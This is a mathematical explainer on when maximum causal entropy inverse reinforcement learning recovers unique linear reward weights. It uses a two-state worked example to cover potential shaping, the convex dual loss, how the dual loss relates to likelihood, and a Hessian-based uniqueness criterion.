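# Uniqueness of reward weights in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards

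## What does maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning try to recover?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an agent pursues from the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward function, which gives each step a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. The reward function is often hard to write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name walking and driving as tasks that people perform easily but would struggle to express as a reward function. Recordings of people walking and driving, however, are easy to obtain.

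Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning (MCE IRL) in 2010, and in 2022 Gleave and Toyer called it the most popular formulation of IRL. It models the demonstrator as an agent that seeks reward and gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, so an occasional bad move counts as noise and does not rule out every sensible reward. In its basic form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation that an analyst chooses beforehand, and the method usually returns exactly one set of weights.

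### States, actions and rewards

The standard model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution over starting states, a reward r(s, a) for each pair of state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability π(a | s) of taking each action. An agent that follows a policy produces a run of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, and the discounted return of the run is

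r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

A reward one step later therefore counts for γ times as much. A plain optimiser uses a policy with the highest expected return.

Difficulties arise even in a world with two states, 1 and 2. In each state the agent can choose "stay" or "move", and both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 1/2 and the agent starts in state 1. Rewards depend on the state and action, so a reward here is a list of four numbers, for (1, stay), (1, move), (2, stay) and (2, move), in that order. The expert chooses "move" with probability 3/4 in state 1 and "stay" with probability 3/4 in state 2, so its next state is 2 with probability 3/4 from either state.

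In the inverse problem, we know the expert's behaviour and everything in the decision process except the reward r, which we want to recover. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding the reward that best explains either the expert's policy or a set of recorded runs. With enough recordings, the difference hardly matters. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that if the expert keeps returning to every state, the share of visits to a state on which it takes a given action converges to the policy's probability for that action. The two-state expert keeps returning to both states, so we can treat its four action probabilities as known exactly. Any remaining ambiguity in the reward is then not due to small samples.

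The policy is enough for someone who only wants to copy the expert. Recovering the reward is useful because it should still apply when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, can make a learned policy useless while the reward still describes what the agent wants. Cao and colleagues make the same point by citing the economist Robert Lucas, who argued that patterns fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy break down when that policy changes.

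### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere can explain the behaviour of any expert that simply maximises return, but it is uninformative because every policy then has return zero and is therefore optimal. Any constant reward has the same problem. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identified this degeneracy as a key issue for all three of their algorithms.

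The problem is worse for the two-state expert, which presses both buttons in both states. A plain optimiser would do this only if the buttons were exactly tied in each state, and a reward that ties them everywhere makes every policy optimal. Plain optimisation can therefore explain the figure of 3/4 only with rewards that would explain 1/10 equally well.

A second kind of ambiguity remains under better models of the agent. Choose any number η(s) for each state, and add to the reward the term

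η(s) − γ E[η(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. This operation is potential shaping. Its effect on a run is easy to follow. The first step adds η(s₀) − γ η(s₁) to the return, on average. The second step, discounted once, adds γ η(s₁) − γ² η(s₂). The sum telescopes, and only η(s₀) is left. Every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount, so no comparison between policies changes. An agent that values randomness as well as reward is equally unaffected, because the shaping term leaves the randomness of its choices alone. Ng and colleagues introduced the idea in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They proved that shaping preserves optimal policies, and that any other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, may spoil them unless one assumes more about the decision process.

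In the two-state world the shaping term has four components:

| State and button | Next state | Expert's probability | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 1 | 1/4 | ½ η(1) |
| 1, move | 2 | 3/4 | η(1) − ½ η(2) |
| 2, stay | 2 | 3/4 | ½ η(2) |
| 2, move | 1 | 1/4 | η(2) − ½ η(1) |

Constants are a special case. If η equals 2c in both states, all four components equal c.

The shaping subspace U of a given world is the set of all shaping terms it allows. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as U = span(E − γP). Here E is the matrix that copies a function of the state to every action, and P is the matrix of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each state. The dimension of U is the number of states, because no two choices of η give the same shaping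 term. If two did, their difference δ would satisfy δ(s) = γ E[δ(s′)] for every state and action. The largest absolute value of δ would then be at most γ times itself, so δ would have to be zero, since γ is below 1. In the two-state world, U is therefore a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional space of rewards. U depends on the dynamics and the discount factor as well as on the number of states.

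### The soft-optimal policy

MCE IRL removes the first ambiguity by changing the model of the agent. The entropy of a probability distribution, −Σ p log p, measures how random it is. It is zero for a certain outcome and log 2 for a fair coin. The causal entropy of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the entropies of its action choices, each given only what has happened so far. It leaves out the randomness of the environment's transitions. Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole runs would include this randomness, and maximising it would push the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

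The soft-optimal policy is the one policy that maximises expected return plus causal entropy, the latter here with weight 1. Two equations determine it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is what the agent can expect, reward and entropy bonus together, from taking action a now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. V(s) is its expectation before it has chosen. The log of a sum of exponentials behaves like a softened maximum. With two actions worth 10 and 0 it comes to barely more than 10, and with two actions both worth 0 it comes to log 2, which is the bonus for tossing a fair coin between them. The policy itself follows from the two quantities:

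π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The agent takes every action with positive probability, and better actions with higher probability. Cao and colleagues weight the entropy by a general parameter λ. As λ approaches zero, the agent simply maximises expected reward, and as λ grows, its choices approach uniform randomness. Setting λ to 1 amounts to choosing the unit of reward.

For such an agent, zero reward no longer explains every behavior, because it would lead the agent to press each button half the time, which the two-state expert does not do.

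One reward that fits is r = log π, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities, which in the two-state world is (log ¼, log ¾, log ¾, log ¼). Suppose V is zero in both states. Then Q equals r, and exp Q sums to ¼ + ¾ = 1 in each state. The logarithm of that sum is 0, which matches the assumed V. The resulting policy is exp(log π), which is the expert's. The same construction works in any decision process for any policy that gives every action some probability. This reward describes an agent that likes or dislikes each button press itself and does not care where it leads. Cao and colleagues call such a demonstrator myopic.

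All other fitting rewards differ from log π by a shaping term. The exact statement is a theorem of Cao and colleagues: take a policy with all probabilities positive and any function v of the state, and there is exactly one reward under which that policy is soft-optimal and v is its value function, namely

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

The policy places no restriction on v, so even complete knowledge of a soft-optimal policy determines the reward only up to U. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write the set of candidate rewards as log π + U. This is consistent with a parameter count. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries and a policy has n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers undetermined. For the two-state expert, the reward has four entries and the policy has two independent probabilities, so two numbers are undetermined.

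Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, reach the same result in a slightly different setting. They let the reward depend on the next state too, which adds one more freedom: one can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as its expectation stays put. They also prove that if the observer has recorded runs and not the policy itself, rewards in states that no run can reach are completely free. The two-state expert visits both states, so its world has no such blind spot. (Their potentials carry the opposite sign, γη(s′) − η(s), which produces the same set of shaping terms.)

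Rewards in the candidate set can look very different from each other. Adding log 4 to every entry of log π gives (0, log 3, log 3, 0), which is in the set because a constant is a shaping term. This reward can be read as giving the expert log 3 whenever a press lands it in state 2. Shaping it with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = 4 log 3, using the table, gives (0, −log 3, log 27, log 81). Now "move" has a negative reward in state 1 and a higher reward than "stay" in state 2. The soft-optimal policy is still exactly the same, because an agent that leaves state 2 gives up the large rewards available there on the next step.

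Watching the expert in the original world cannot distinguish the two rewards, but they would lead to different behavior if the world changed. If the "move" button in state 2 breaks and leaves the agent where it is, both buttons have the same future, so only the immediate rewards matter. The agent then chooses "stay" with probability 3/4 under the first reward and 1/4 under the second.

The policy does determine the scale of the reward if the weight on entropy is known. Doubling the first reward to (0, log 9, log 9, 0) would not change the best policy without the entropy term, but it moves the soft-optimal probabilities from 3/4 to 9/10.

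### Linear rewards and feature expectations

In practice people rarely search over all rewards. They choose d features φ₁, …, φ_d, each a function of state and action, and consider only rewards of the form

r(s, a) = θ₁ φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a)

The entries of θ are the reward weights. In matrix form, r = Φθ, where Φ has one column for each feature. The feature span is the set of all rewards of this form.

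One attraction of a linear reward is that it has few unknowns. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known helicopter project in which researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Learning 24 weights is manageable, whereas learning a separate reward for every position, speed and control input would not be. The weights are also readable, because they show how the expert trades off the features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) helped to establish the approach. Its motivating case was driving, where it may be hard to write down exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants.

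The choice of features also encodes prior knowledge, because an analyst who leaves one out treats it as irrelevant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count linearity in features among the structural assumptions that a parameterised reward can encode. Their features can be either hand-designed reward terms or representations from a pretrained model.

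Linearity also makes it easier to compare the expert with an imitator. The feature expectation of a policy is the expected discounted sum of each feature under that policy. In the two-state world, a single feature could equal 1 when a press lands in state 2 and 0 otherwise. The expert's presses land there with probability 3/4 at every step, so its feature expectation is ¾ × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 3/2. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected return is θ times its feature expectation. An imitator that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore earns the same expected return under the expert's weights, whatever those weights are.

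Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may never recover the expert's reward, but it performs nearly as well as the expert under that reward, which is enough for imitation. MCE IRL also selects a single policy among those whose feature statistics match the expert's. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the approach to large populations of agents, restates the principle of choosing the matching policy with the greatest causal entropy, as the least biased explanation of the data. That policy is soft-optimal for some reward in the feature span, and the weights of that reward minimise a convex function called the dual loss.

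Even perfect knowledge of the two-state expert's policy leaves a two-dimensional family of possible rewards, some of which lead to opposite predictions for a broken button. Yet once an analyst has chosen features, the dual loss for the same policy usually has one minimiser, and the method reports a single reward. This raises the question of whether the demonstrations or the analyst's choice of features determined the weight vector.

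## How does matching feature expectations become a convex problem?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches feature expectations by building a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert's return exceeds that of every listed policy by the widest margin, then adds an optimal policy for those weights to the list. Once the widest margin is at most a tolerance ε, some mixture of the listed policies has a feature expectation within ε of the expert's, so the mixture's return is within ε of the expert's under any weights of length at most 1.

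The two-state world illustrates this with a single feature that equals 1 in state 2 and 0 in state 1. The expert is in state 2 with probability 3/4 at every step after the first, so its feature expectation is f = ¾ × (½ + ¼ + …) = 3/4. Suppose the list starts with the policy that always presses "stay", which never leaves state 1 and so has feature expectation 0. The expert does better than this policy under any positive weight. The optimal policy for a positive weight goes to state 2 and stays there, so its feature expectation is 1. No weight makes the expert better than both policies, so the algorithm stops. The imitator matches the expert by choosing randomly between the two policies once, before the run begins. It goes to state 2 for good with probability 3/4 and otherwise stays in state 1 for good.

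This mixture behaves quite differently from the expert, which keeps switching between the states. Many other policies match too. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of heading for state 2 from state 1 and from state 2, the feature expectation is 2p₁ / (2 + p₁ − p₂). It equals 3/4 whenever p₁ = (6 − 3p₂)/5. Here are three of the matching policies:

| Policy | p₁ | p₂ | Feature expectation | Causal entropy |
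|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves state 1 three times in five, never leaves state 2 | 3/5 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.84 |
| The expert | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1.12 |
| Always leaves state 1, leaves state 2 two times in three | 1 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 0.48 |

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) proposed choosing, among all distributions over behaviour that match the expert's feature expectations, the one with the greatest entropy. Any other choice would add a preference that the feature expectations do not imply. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) replaced the entropy of whole runs with causal entropy and justified the rule in terms of prediction. Suppose an adversary may choose any expert with the given feature expectations, and for each action the expert takes, a forecaster incurs a loss equal to the negative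 logarithm of the probability it gave that action. The policy with the greatest causal entropy has the smallest worst-case loss.

In the two-state world, the rule selects the expert's policy. Along the line of matching policies, the causal entropy is 1.25 times the entropy of a coin with bias p₁ plus 0.75 times the entropy of a coin with bias p₂. This sum is largest at the expert's policy, where p₁ = p₂ = 3/4.

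### The constrained problem

The rule can be written as an optimisation problem over action probabilities, but Gleave and Toyer point out that this problem is not convex. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their feature expectations. For example, averaging the two policies on Abbeel and Ng's list with weights 1/4 and 3/4 gives a policy that leaves state 1 with probability 3/4 and never leaves state 2. Its feature expectation is 6/7, but the average of the two policies' feature expectations with the same weights is 3/4.

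The problem becomes convex if the variables are discounted visit counts. The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state and action, the number

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability that the agent is in s and takes a at time t)

The two-state expert's occupancy measure is 5/16 for (1, stay), 15/16 for (1, move), 9/16 for (2, stay) and 3/16 for (2, move). These values sum to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. An occupancy measure determines its policy in every state the agent visits, because π(a | s) is μ(s, a) divided by the state's total μ(s). Tossing a coin once and then following one of two policies averages their occupancy measures. Abbeel and Ng's mixture has the occupancy measure (½, ¾, ¾, 0), the same as the first policy in the table.

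A list of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure exactly when the visits balance. The count for each state must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the flow into it from all states and actions. With ρ for the starting distribution, the balance condition is (E − γP)ᵀμ = ρ, which uses the same matrix E − γP that generates the shaping subspace. The feature expectation is Φᵀμ, and the causal entropy is

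H(μ) = −Σ μ(s, a) log [μ(s, a) / μ(s)]

The whole problem is then to maximise H(μ) over μ ≥ 0, subject to (E − γP)ᵀμ = ρ and Φᵀμ = f.

All the constraints are linear, so the feasible set is convex. To see that the objective is concave, suppose an agent secretly tosses a coin to choose between two policies, then follows the chosen one for the whole run. An observer who knows only the current state is at least as uncertain about the next action as one who also knows the result of the toss. The causal entropy of the mixture is therefore at least the average of the two policies' causal entropies. Equality requires the two policies to agree in every state that both visit. Policies that start in the same place and agree in this way visit the same states with the same probabilities, so they have the same occupancy measure. The inequality is therefore strict when the occupancy measures differ.

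Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 claim that their problem is convex is consistent with Gleave and Toyer because the two treatments use different variables. The 2010 proof treats the product of the action probabilities along a whole sequence as the variable, and feature expectations are linear in that product. Gleave and Toyer instead vary the probability of each action separately.

### Where the reward comes from

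So far the problem contains no reward. The reward enters through the standard technique for constrained optimisation, which puts a price on violating each constraint. Attach a number θᵢ to the constraint on feature i and form the Lagrangian

L(μ, θ) = H(μ) + θ · (Φᵀμ − f)

The term θ · Φᵀμ is the expected return of μ under the reward Φθ. So for fixed θ, the policy that maximises the Lagrangian is the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and the multipliers θ are the reward weights.

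The soft-optimal equations can be derived directly from the balance condition. Attach a further number v(s) to the balance condition for each state and set the derivative with respect to μ(s, a) to zero. The derivative of H is −log π(a | s), so

−log π(a | s) + r(s, a) − v(s) + γ E[v(s′)] = 0

With Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)], the equation becomes π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − v(s)). The action probabilities in each state must add to 1, so v(s) is the log of the sum of exp(Q(s, a)) over actions, which is the soft value function V. Solving the equation for r gives Cao and colleagues' formula for all the rewards that fit a policy. The shaping term in that formula thus comes from the Lagrange multipliers v(s) on the balance conditions.

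For a given θ, no other policy does as well as the soft-optimal one. With Q fixed in a state, the objective for any distribution p over actions is Σ p Q − Σ p log p, which equals V minus the relative entropy of p with respect to the soft-optimal policy. Relative entropy measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use this fact, which they credit to Donsker and Varadhan, to prove that the optimal policy is also unique in infinite state and action spaces, except for behaviour in situations that occur with probability zero.

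### The dual loss and its gradient

Let V(θ) be the soft-optimal value for the weights θ, averaged over the starting distribution. Maximising the Lagrangian over μ leaves a function of θ alone, the dual loss:

V(θ) − θ · f

The dual loss is convex because, for each fixed μ, the Lagrangian is linear in θ plus a constant, and the maximum of any collection of such functions is convex. If μ matches the expert's feature expectations f, the penalty term in the Lagrangian is zero, so H(μ) is a lower bound on the dual loss at every θ. If a minimiser exists, its soft-optimal policy matches f, and the loss there equals the greatest causal entropy of any matching policy.

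The gradient is simple. When θ changes slightly, the soft-optimal policy changes too, but that adjustment has no first-order effect on a value that the policy already maximises. Only the direct effect of the new weights on the return remains, and this is the policy's own feature expectation. Hence

gradient of the dual loss = (feature expectation of the soft-optimal policy for θ) − f

Gleave and Toyer's algorithm alternates between computing the soft-optimal policy for the current weights and changing each weight in proportion to the expert's feature expectation minus the policy's. If the expert collects a feature more often than the policy does, that feature's weight increases. Where the gradient is zero, the two feature expectations are equal.

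In the two-state world, let w be the weight on "in state 2". Both buttons in state 2 pay w, both buttons in state 1 pay nothing, and the same two destinations are available from either state. It follows that V(2) = V(1) + w, and the recursion for state 1 becomes V(1) = ½V(1) + log(1 + e^(w/2)). The dual loss is therefore

2 log(1 + e^(w/2)) − 0.75w

The soft-optimal policy moves to state 2 with probability e^(w/2) / (1 + e^(w/2)) at every step, and this is also its feature expectation. Setting it equal to 3/4 gives e^(w/2) = 3, so w = 2 log 3 ≈ 2.197. With a step size of 4, the algorithm moves the weight from 0 to 1, then to 1.51, then to 1.79, and so on towards 2.197. The loss falls from 1.39 at w = 0 to a minimum of 1.12, which is the expert's causal entropy in the table. This reward is exactly the earlier reward of log 3 per landing in state 2 plus a shaping term with η(1) = 0 and η(2)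 = 2 log 3.

The weight is also the rate at which the maximum causal entropy falls as the required feature expectation increases. At a feature expectation of 3/4, this rate is 2.197 per unit.

### A unique policy without a unique weight

Three distinct claims about this problem are easy to confuse: that the policy is unique, that a minimising weight vector exists, and that this vector is unique.

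The policy is unique under the weakest condition, which is that some policy achieves f. An occupancy measure with the greatest causal entropy then exists, because H is continuous and the feasible set is closed and bounded. It is unique because the midpoint of two such measures would also match f and would have more causal entropy. This fixes the agent's behaviour in every state it visits. The choice of features determines which policies match f, but the argument does not require the features to be independent of each other.

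The dual loss may have no minimising weight vector. Suppose every demonstration goes straight to state 2 and stays there, so that f = 1. Only one course of behaviour matches, and its causal entropy is zero. The dual loss is then 2 log(1 + e^(w/2)) − w = 2 log(1 + e^(−w/2)), which falls towards zero as w grows but never reaches it. The loss is about 0.013 at w = 10 and 0.00009 at w = 20, and gradient descent keeps increasing the weight without limit. A soft-optimal agent with a finite weight sometimes takes the wrong action, so it cannot match a demonstrator who never does. The minimising weight grows slowly as f approaches 1, from 9.19 at f = 0.99 to 13.81 at f = 0.999.

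In general, a minimiser exists exactly when f lies in the interior of the set of feature expectations that policies can achieve (the relative interior, if redundant features make the set flat). Every soft-optimal policy gives positive probability to every action, which puts its feature expectation in the interior, so no finite weights can match a point on the boundary. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) assume a version of this condition in their derivation, requiring that some policy can satisfy the constraints and that the modelled distribution gives every action positive probability. Where this fails, they suggest relaxing the constraints slightly.

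Small samples often produce boundary cases. An analyst who records and models only three presses by the two-state expert has a (3/4)³, or about 42%, chance of seeing only presses towards state 2. A similar problem can arise with real data. The 2008 paper fitted 22 road features, including counts of hard left turns, to GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. If no recorded trip had contained a hard left turn, and such turns were always avoidable, minimising the unpenalised loss would have driven the reward weight on hard left turns to minus infinity.

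Random transitions can put the estimate of f outside the achievable set. Suppose the "move" button in state 1 works only nine times in ten. No policy can then achieve a feature expectation above 18/19. But a single recorded run in which the first press works and the expert then stays in state 2 has a feature count of 1. The dual loss for this run has no lower bound, because once w is large, it falls by at least 1/19 for each unit increase in w. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) avoid this by computing both feature expectations under the known transition probabilities. In practice, this means first estimating the expert's action probabilities, then calculating the feature expectation they would produce in the model, where lucky runs count only in proportion to their probability.

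Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead guarantee that a minimiser exists by searching only among weights whose length is at most a chosen bound. For the demonstrator with f = 1, however, the minimising weight equals the bound.

If a minimiser exists, whether it is unique depends on whether the loss is curved in every direction. With the single feature "in state 2", the loss is curved and the minimiser is unique. With a second feature, "in state 1", adding the same amount to both weights changes the reward by a constant and does not change the loss. The weights (0, 2.197) and (5, 7.197) are therefore both minimisers and give the same soft-optimal policy.

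### Is the dual loss a likelihood?

Many descriptions of MCE IRL skip the constrained problem and present the method as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. Ziebart and colleagues (2010) also call the solution of the dual problem the maximum likelihood estimate. Whether the dual solution matches the weights that maximize the likelihood depends on the amount of data and the randomness of the environment.

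For a single run, the soft-optimal equations give −log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(sₜ) − r(sₜ, aₜ) − γ E[V(sₜ₊₁)]. Sum over time with weights γᵗ, and almost everything cancels. The discounted negative log-likelihood of the run equals V(θ) minus the run's return, plus a sum of terms of the form

V(sₜ₊₁) − E[V(sₜ₊₁)]

each discounted to its own time step. Each term measures how lucky a transition was, that is, how much better the state the agent landed in was than the average outcome of its action. (The identity assumes a fixed starting state. A random start adds one more luck term.)

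If we replace the single run with the expert's true distribution over runs, the luck terms average to zero and the dual loss equals the expected negative log-likelihood. Under deterministic transitions, the luck terms are zero in every run, so the two objectives also agree on finite samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved both statements in 2026 for undiscounted tasks of fixed length and general reward classes. Gleave and Toyer had already noted that the step from one objective to the other fails for a finite sample, but considered it a reasonable approximation for large datasets.

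With discounting, the likelihood that matches the dual loss raises each action's probability to the power γᵗ, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the result does not define a probability distribution over runs. If γ = ½, the tenth press counts 1/512 as much as the first. An ordinary maximum likelihood fit weights every press equally, so it can return a different w than minimizing the dual loss would on the same recordings of the two-state expert, even though the world is deterministic.

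With random transitions and finite data, the negative log-likelihood can also fail to be convex. Ziebart and colleagues mentioned this in a 2008 footnote without giving details. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two steps, two states x and y, and two actions a and b. The agent starts in x. Action a always leads to y, and action b leads to x or y with equal probability. Only the second step has rewards, which are θₓ for action a in x, θᵧ for action a in y, and zero for action b. The dataset is one run, in which the agent chose b, landed in y and chose a. The negative log-likelihood is about 1.29 at the weights (2, 4) and 1.48 at (−4, 2). At their midpoint (−1, 3) it is about 1.64, which is higher than at either end, so the function is not convex.

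The luck term causes the hump in the loss. When transitions are deterministic, the value of the next state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. In this run, the agent could have landed in x but did not, so nothing cancels the term −½V(x). Since V(x) is convex in θₓ, this term is concave, and it makes the loss non-convex.

The dual loss for the same run is convex, but its weakness is that it depends on the run only through the feature counts. These include reaching y and choosing a there, but not the choice at the first step. Only an agent that chooses a at the first step can be sure of producing these counts. As θᵧ grows, the dual loss falls towards zero and the fitted policy's probability of choosing a at the first step approaches 1, even though the demonstrator chose b. The likelihood also depends on the first choice, so it would heavily penalise this policy.

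One run is an extreme case, and the difference shrinks as data accumulate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the error in the weights, measured by its effect on the loss, falls as 1/n, where n is the number of runs. The constant multiplying 1/n depends on the variance of the feature counts. For a realizable expert in a deterministic world, with entropy weight 1, the constant is the number of features, and no estimator can do better by more than a constant or logarithmic factor. Random transitions can make the constant larger. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that maximum likelihood would avoid this increase, but its objective is non-convex. Whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and tractable in worlds with random transitions is an open question.

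This choice did not arise in the taxi study because its road network was a deterministic decision process, so the likelihood had no spurious optima. The states were the network's more than 300,000 road segments.

### What the entropy principle chooses

The 2008 paper identifies two ambiguities: each policy can be optimal for many rewards, and many policies lead to the same feature counts. It then applies the entropy principle to "ambiguities in choosing distributions" over behaviour and reports that the result is a single stochastic policy. Two years later, Ziebart and colleagues again describe the criterion as a way to select a single policy among those that match the feature counts. In both papers, the principle resolves the second ambiguity, which concerns behaviour.

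Later accounts often describe the maximum entropy principle as choosing a reward instead. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Ziebart and colleagues with using it to choose "the most non-committal consistent reward". Gleave and Toyer write that the principle breaks ties between reward functions, and that MCE IRL chooses the reward whose policy has the greatest causal entropy.

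Gleave and Toyer's wording is misleading for soft-optimal agents. Causal entropy is a property of a policy, so rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have the same causal entropy. The rewards (0, log 3, log 3, 0) and (0, −log 3, log 27, log 81) both produce the two-state expert's behaviour, with a causal entropy of 1.12, so maximising causal entropy cannot distinguish between them. The same is true of the weights (0, 2.197) and (5, 7.197) on the two state features. The wording makes more sense for a plain optimiser, whose reward may leave several actions tied. In that case, the principle selects one of the tied policies, and the weights of the corresponding reward are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature constraints.

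## When is the minimising weight vector unique?

The entropy principle determines how the agent behaves, but whether one weight vector or many produce that behaviour depends on the shape of the dual loss. This convex loss can be shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, or like a trough, with a line of them. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, shows which shape it has. The curvature along a direction ξ is ξ · Hξ, which is zero along the bottom of a trough.

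The dual loss is V(θ) − θ · f. The second term is linear in θ, so the Hessian does not depend on the expert's feature expectation f. With the single feature "in state 2", the two-state expert has the loss 2 log(1 + e^(w/2)) − 0.75w. An expert who heads for state 2 only one time in ten has the same loss with 0.1w in place of 0.75w, and the two losses have the same second derivative at every w. The demonstrations therefore affect whether a minimiser exists and where it lies, but not whether there can be more than one, which an analyst can determine before recording any demonstrations.

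### The curvature of the dual loss

To derive the Hessian, treat the i-th feature as if it were a reward and leave out the entropy bonus. Let qᵢ(s, a) be the expected discounted sum of that feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy π, and let vᵢ(s) be the average of qᵢ(s, a) over the policy's choices. The difference

Aᵢ(s, a) = qᵢ(s, a) − vᵢ(s)

is the feature's advantage: how much more of the feature the agent collects by taking a now than by choosing as it usually does.

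Differentiating the two soft-optimal equations with respect to θᵢ gives

∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ = φᵢ(s, a) + γ E[∂V(s′)/∂θᵢ]

∂V(s)/∂θᵢ = Σₐ π(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂θᵢ

These are exactly the equations that define qᵢ and vᵢ, so qᵢ is the derivative of Q and vᵢ is the derivative of V. Since π = exp(Q − V), it follows that

∂π(a | s)/∂θⱼ = π(a | s) Aⱼ(s, a)

A higher weight on a feature shifts probability towards actions with a positive advantage in it. Now differentiate V a second time. The change in π contributes Σₐ π Aⱼ qᵢ, which equals Σₐ π Aᵢ Aⱼ because Aⱼ averages to zero over the policy. This is the covariance of the two advantages in state s. The rest is γ times the expected second derivative at the next state, which splits in the same way. Following the recursion forward in time and averaging over starting states gives

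Hᵢⱼ(θ) = Σ μ(s, a) Aᵢ(s, a) Aⱼ(s, a)

where μ is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for θ. In words, the Hessian is the expected discounted sum, over the states the agent visits, of the covariance of the features' advantages. In 2026 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved the undiscounted version for tasks of fixed length, including tasks with infinitely many states.

For the two-state expert and the feature "in state 2", the expected feature sum is 3/4 from state 1 and 7/4 from state 2. The rest follows by arithmetic:

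| State and button | Visit count μ | Feature sum q | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stay | 5/16 | 3/8 | −3/8 |
| 1, move | 15/16 | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| 2, stay | 9/16 | 15/8 | 1/8 |
| 2, move | 3/16 | 11/8 | −3/8 |

The squared advantages, each multiplied by its visit count, sum to 3/32. The second derivative of 2 log(1 + e^(w/2)) − 0.75w at the optimum is also 3/32.

Curvature also affects how precisely finite data determine a weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour apply the standard large-sample formula to this loss. For a single fitted weight, the formula gives a variance equal to the variance of the feature total in one run, divided by the number of runs and by the square of the curvature. Here the feature total has variance 1/16, so 100 long runs give a standard error of about 0.27 for the weight of 2.197. The error grows as the curvature shrinks, and at zero curvature no number of runs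 can determine the weight.

### Flat directions

The curvature in a direction ξ is the sum over states and actions of μ(s, a) times the squared advantage of the reward Φξ. No term is negative, and μ is positive at every reachable state and action because every soft-optimal policy gives every action positive probability. The curvature is therefore zero only if Φξ has zero advantage at every reachable state and action.

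A reward with zero advantage everywhere is a shaping term. If v is its value function, zero advantage means that each action is worth exactly v(s):

(Φξ)(s, a) + γ E[v(s′)] = v(s)

Rearranging gives Φξ = v(s) − γ E[v(s′)], which is potential shaping with η = v. Conversely, if Φξ is a shaping term, then by the same telescoping sum the expected discounted return from s is η(s) whatever actions are taken, so no action has an advantage over any other.

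Neither this criterion nor the set of reachable states depends on θ, so a direction that is flat at one weight vector is flat at all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state this as a corollary. If the loss has positive curvature in every direction at one point, it therefore does so everywhere. Troughs are also straight and never end. Adding tξ to θ, for a flat ξ and any real t, leaves the policy unchanged and changes both V(θ) and θ · f by t times the average of η over starting states, because the expert also earns exactly that much from the shaping term. The loss therefore stays constant.

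The last step assumes that f is the feature expectation of some policy in the model. Raw counts from a few runs in a random world may not satisfy this. In the lucky run from earlier, a "move" button that works nine times in ten succeeds on the first press, and the expert then stays in state 2. Suppose the features are four indicators, one for each pair of state and button. Shaping with η(1) = 0 and η(2) = 1 is a flat direction from which every policy earns 0 on average, but this run earns 0.05. The loss computed from the run therefore falls by 0.05 per unit along this direction without limit, so no minimiser exists. Ziebart and colleagues' way of computing f makes the loss constant along this direction, which restores the line of minimisers.

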